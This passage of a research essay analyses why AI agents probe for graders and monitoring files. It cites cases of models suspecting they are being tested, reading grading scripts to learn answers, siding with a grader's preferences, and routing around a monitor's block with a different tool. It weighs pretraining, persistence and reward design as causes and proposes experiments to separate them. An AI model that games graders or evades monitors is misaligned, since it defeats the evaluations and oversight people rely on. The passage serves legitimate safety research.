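Pretraining can explain why an agent looks for a grader before any training has rewarded this. A model pretrained on thousands of programming projects has learned that they usually have test folders, and roughly where those folders are.

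Kimi K2.6, the model that Mitrani Hadida and colleagues started from, suspected that it was being tested. When they asked it after each task whether the episode had been an evaluation, it almost always answered yes, and its reasons included the policy document and the monitoring file. It had also raised the possibility unprompted in 25% of monitored sales episodes and 10% of unmonitored ones.

The researchers then trained the model on 11,298 invented documents and 718 example tasks. The documents described a world in which workplace policies and rules were ordinary, and never mentioned anyone monitoring the assistant. After this training, the model's average score on the same questions, where 1 means certain that the episode was a test, fell from about 1 to between 0.29 and 0.55 for monitored episodes, and to between 0.08 and 0.29 for unmonitored ones. The example tasks may also have contributed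 to the drop. Kimi K2.6 had already been through other training after pretraining, so its original suspicion can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

Developers could test how much pretraining matters by removing text about AI evaluations, graders and training methods from the pretraining data, then giving filtered and unfiltered models the same reinforcement learning. If such text mainly supplies the idea of probing, the filtered model should start probing later but could catch up once it found a useful grader by chance. The filter would be hard to design because a coding agent needs to know about test scripts and log files.

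Pretraining is a weaker explanation of what changes during reinforcement learning. Every version of o3 in the training run had the same pretraining, yet the later ones were more inclined to side with the grader. Something in the reinforcement learning must have made the model give more weight to the grader's preferences.

### Trying more routes

A capable agent might also come across its grader because it keeps trying. Suppose each new approach an agent tries has a 1% chance of leading it to look at the grading script. An agent that gives up after ten approaches would look at the script in about 10% of tasks, while one that tries a hundred would look in about 63%, even if it is no more interested in how it is graded. The BrowseComp agents fit this pattern, since they turned to the benchmark only after hundreds of failed searches.

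In a small exploratory test by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, persistence looked like an attempt to evade oversight. A second model monitored the agent's actions and could block them. An automatic judge flagged eight episodes as attempts to get around the monitor, all from models with the implanted traits. When the researchers read them, they found that the monitor had blocked a file edit and the agent had continued its legitimate work with a different tool. The agent had also turned down a bribe in all eight. The researchers interpret the flagged behavior as persistence, which the more competent models had more opportunities to show. In a related test, those models submitted finished work in 60–88% of episodes, compared with 24–28% for the original Kimi.

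Probing also requires some basic ability. Two smaller models from Nvidia's Nemotron family went through the same preparation but opened the monitoring file in only 6–10% of episodes, and their behaviour hardly depended on monitoring.

But ability doesn't explain everything. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and persistence alone wouldn't make o3's answers depend so heavily on what it thought the grader preferred. Researchers could separate persistence from interest by counting probes per action, because an agent that is only more persistent should probe more per task but at the same rate per action.

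### What an information-gain reward could add

The other causes account for much of the recorded probing, so the case for information gain has to rest on an effect they can't produce. The strongest case concerns failed attempts, from which an agent trained on an outcome reward often learns nothing.

Suppose an agent makes eight separate attempts at the question with eight possible answers. In two of them, it reads a grading script and learns that the correct answer is even, which is worth 1 bit. In the other six, it learns nothing. It ends each attempt with a guess, and all eight guesses are wrong, which happens about a quarter of the time. With an outcome reward alone, every attempt scores zero and GRPO changes nothing. With an answer-targeted information-gain reward, the average reward is 0.25 bits. After GRPO's usual rescaling, the two attempts that read the script score +1.73 and the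 others score −0.58. Training then makes the agent more likely to read the script, even though doing so didn't help it succeed.

An agent trained with an outcome reward would eventually learn to read the script too, because reading it doubles how often the agent guesses correctly. With the information-gain reward, the agent learns this sooner and with less dependence on luck. Potential-based shaping can speed up learning in this way even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. The difference should be largest on hard tasks, where agents fail most and where several of the recorded cases of probing began.

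A reward that credits feedback for changing the agent's next action could also increase probing. Outcome training made the late version of o3 respond strongly to the grader's preferences. If a developer then added a reward like Kong and colleagues', that version could earn about 0.5 bits on average for finding out those preferences, compared with 0.02 bits for the earlier version. The added reward would directly reinforce finding information that outcome training had taught the agent to act on.

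But the same reward could also reduce probing. Suppose that in the eight attempts above, four agents each ask two good questions and earn 2 bits, two read the script and earn 1 bit, and two learn nothing. The average is 1.25 bits, so reading the script earns less than average and training discourages it. An answer-targeted reward strengthens probing only when probing is more informative than the agent's other options.

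An agent that investigates well also gets stuck less often. In Auzina and colleagues' experiment, the information-gain reward reduced the larger model's failures at Twenty Questions by about 12%. If an agent probed only when it was failing, and probed as often per failure as before, its probing would also fall by about 12%. Nobody knows whether this reduction would outweigh any increase in probing from directly reinforcing informative steps.

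The explanations do make different predictions, so an experiment could distinguish them:

| Cause | When probing should increase |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward | When knowing about the grader or monitor can raise the score |
| Varied training | When the same computation covers more environments with accessible graders |
| Pretraining | When the model has read more about tests, even before reinforcement learning |
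| Persistence | When the agent takes more actions, at the same rate per action |
| Information-gain reward | When probing reveals more about the target than other actions do, even if every attempt fails |

An experiment that only added an information-gain reward to ordinary training could not separate the effect of rewarding information from the effect of rewarding the agent at each step. Step-by-step rewards might change how an agent explores, regardless of what they are for. A third group of agents could receive equally frequent rewards for something else, such as finishing parts of the task. If the agents with the information-gain reward probed more than either other group, at similar levels of success, that would be good evidence that rewarding information was the cause.
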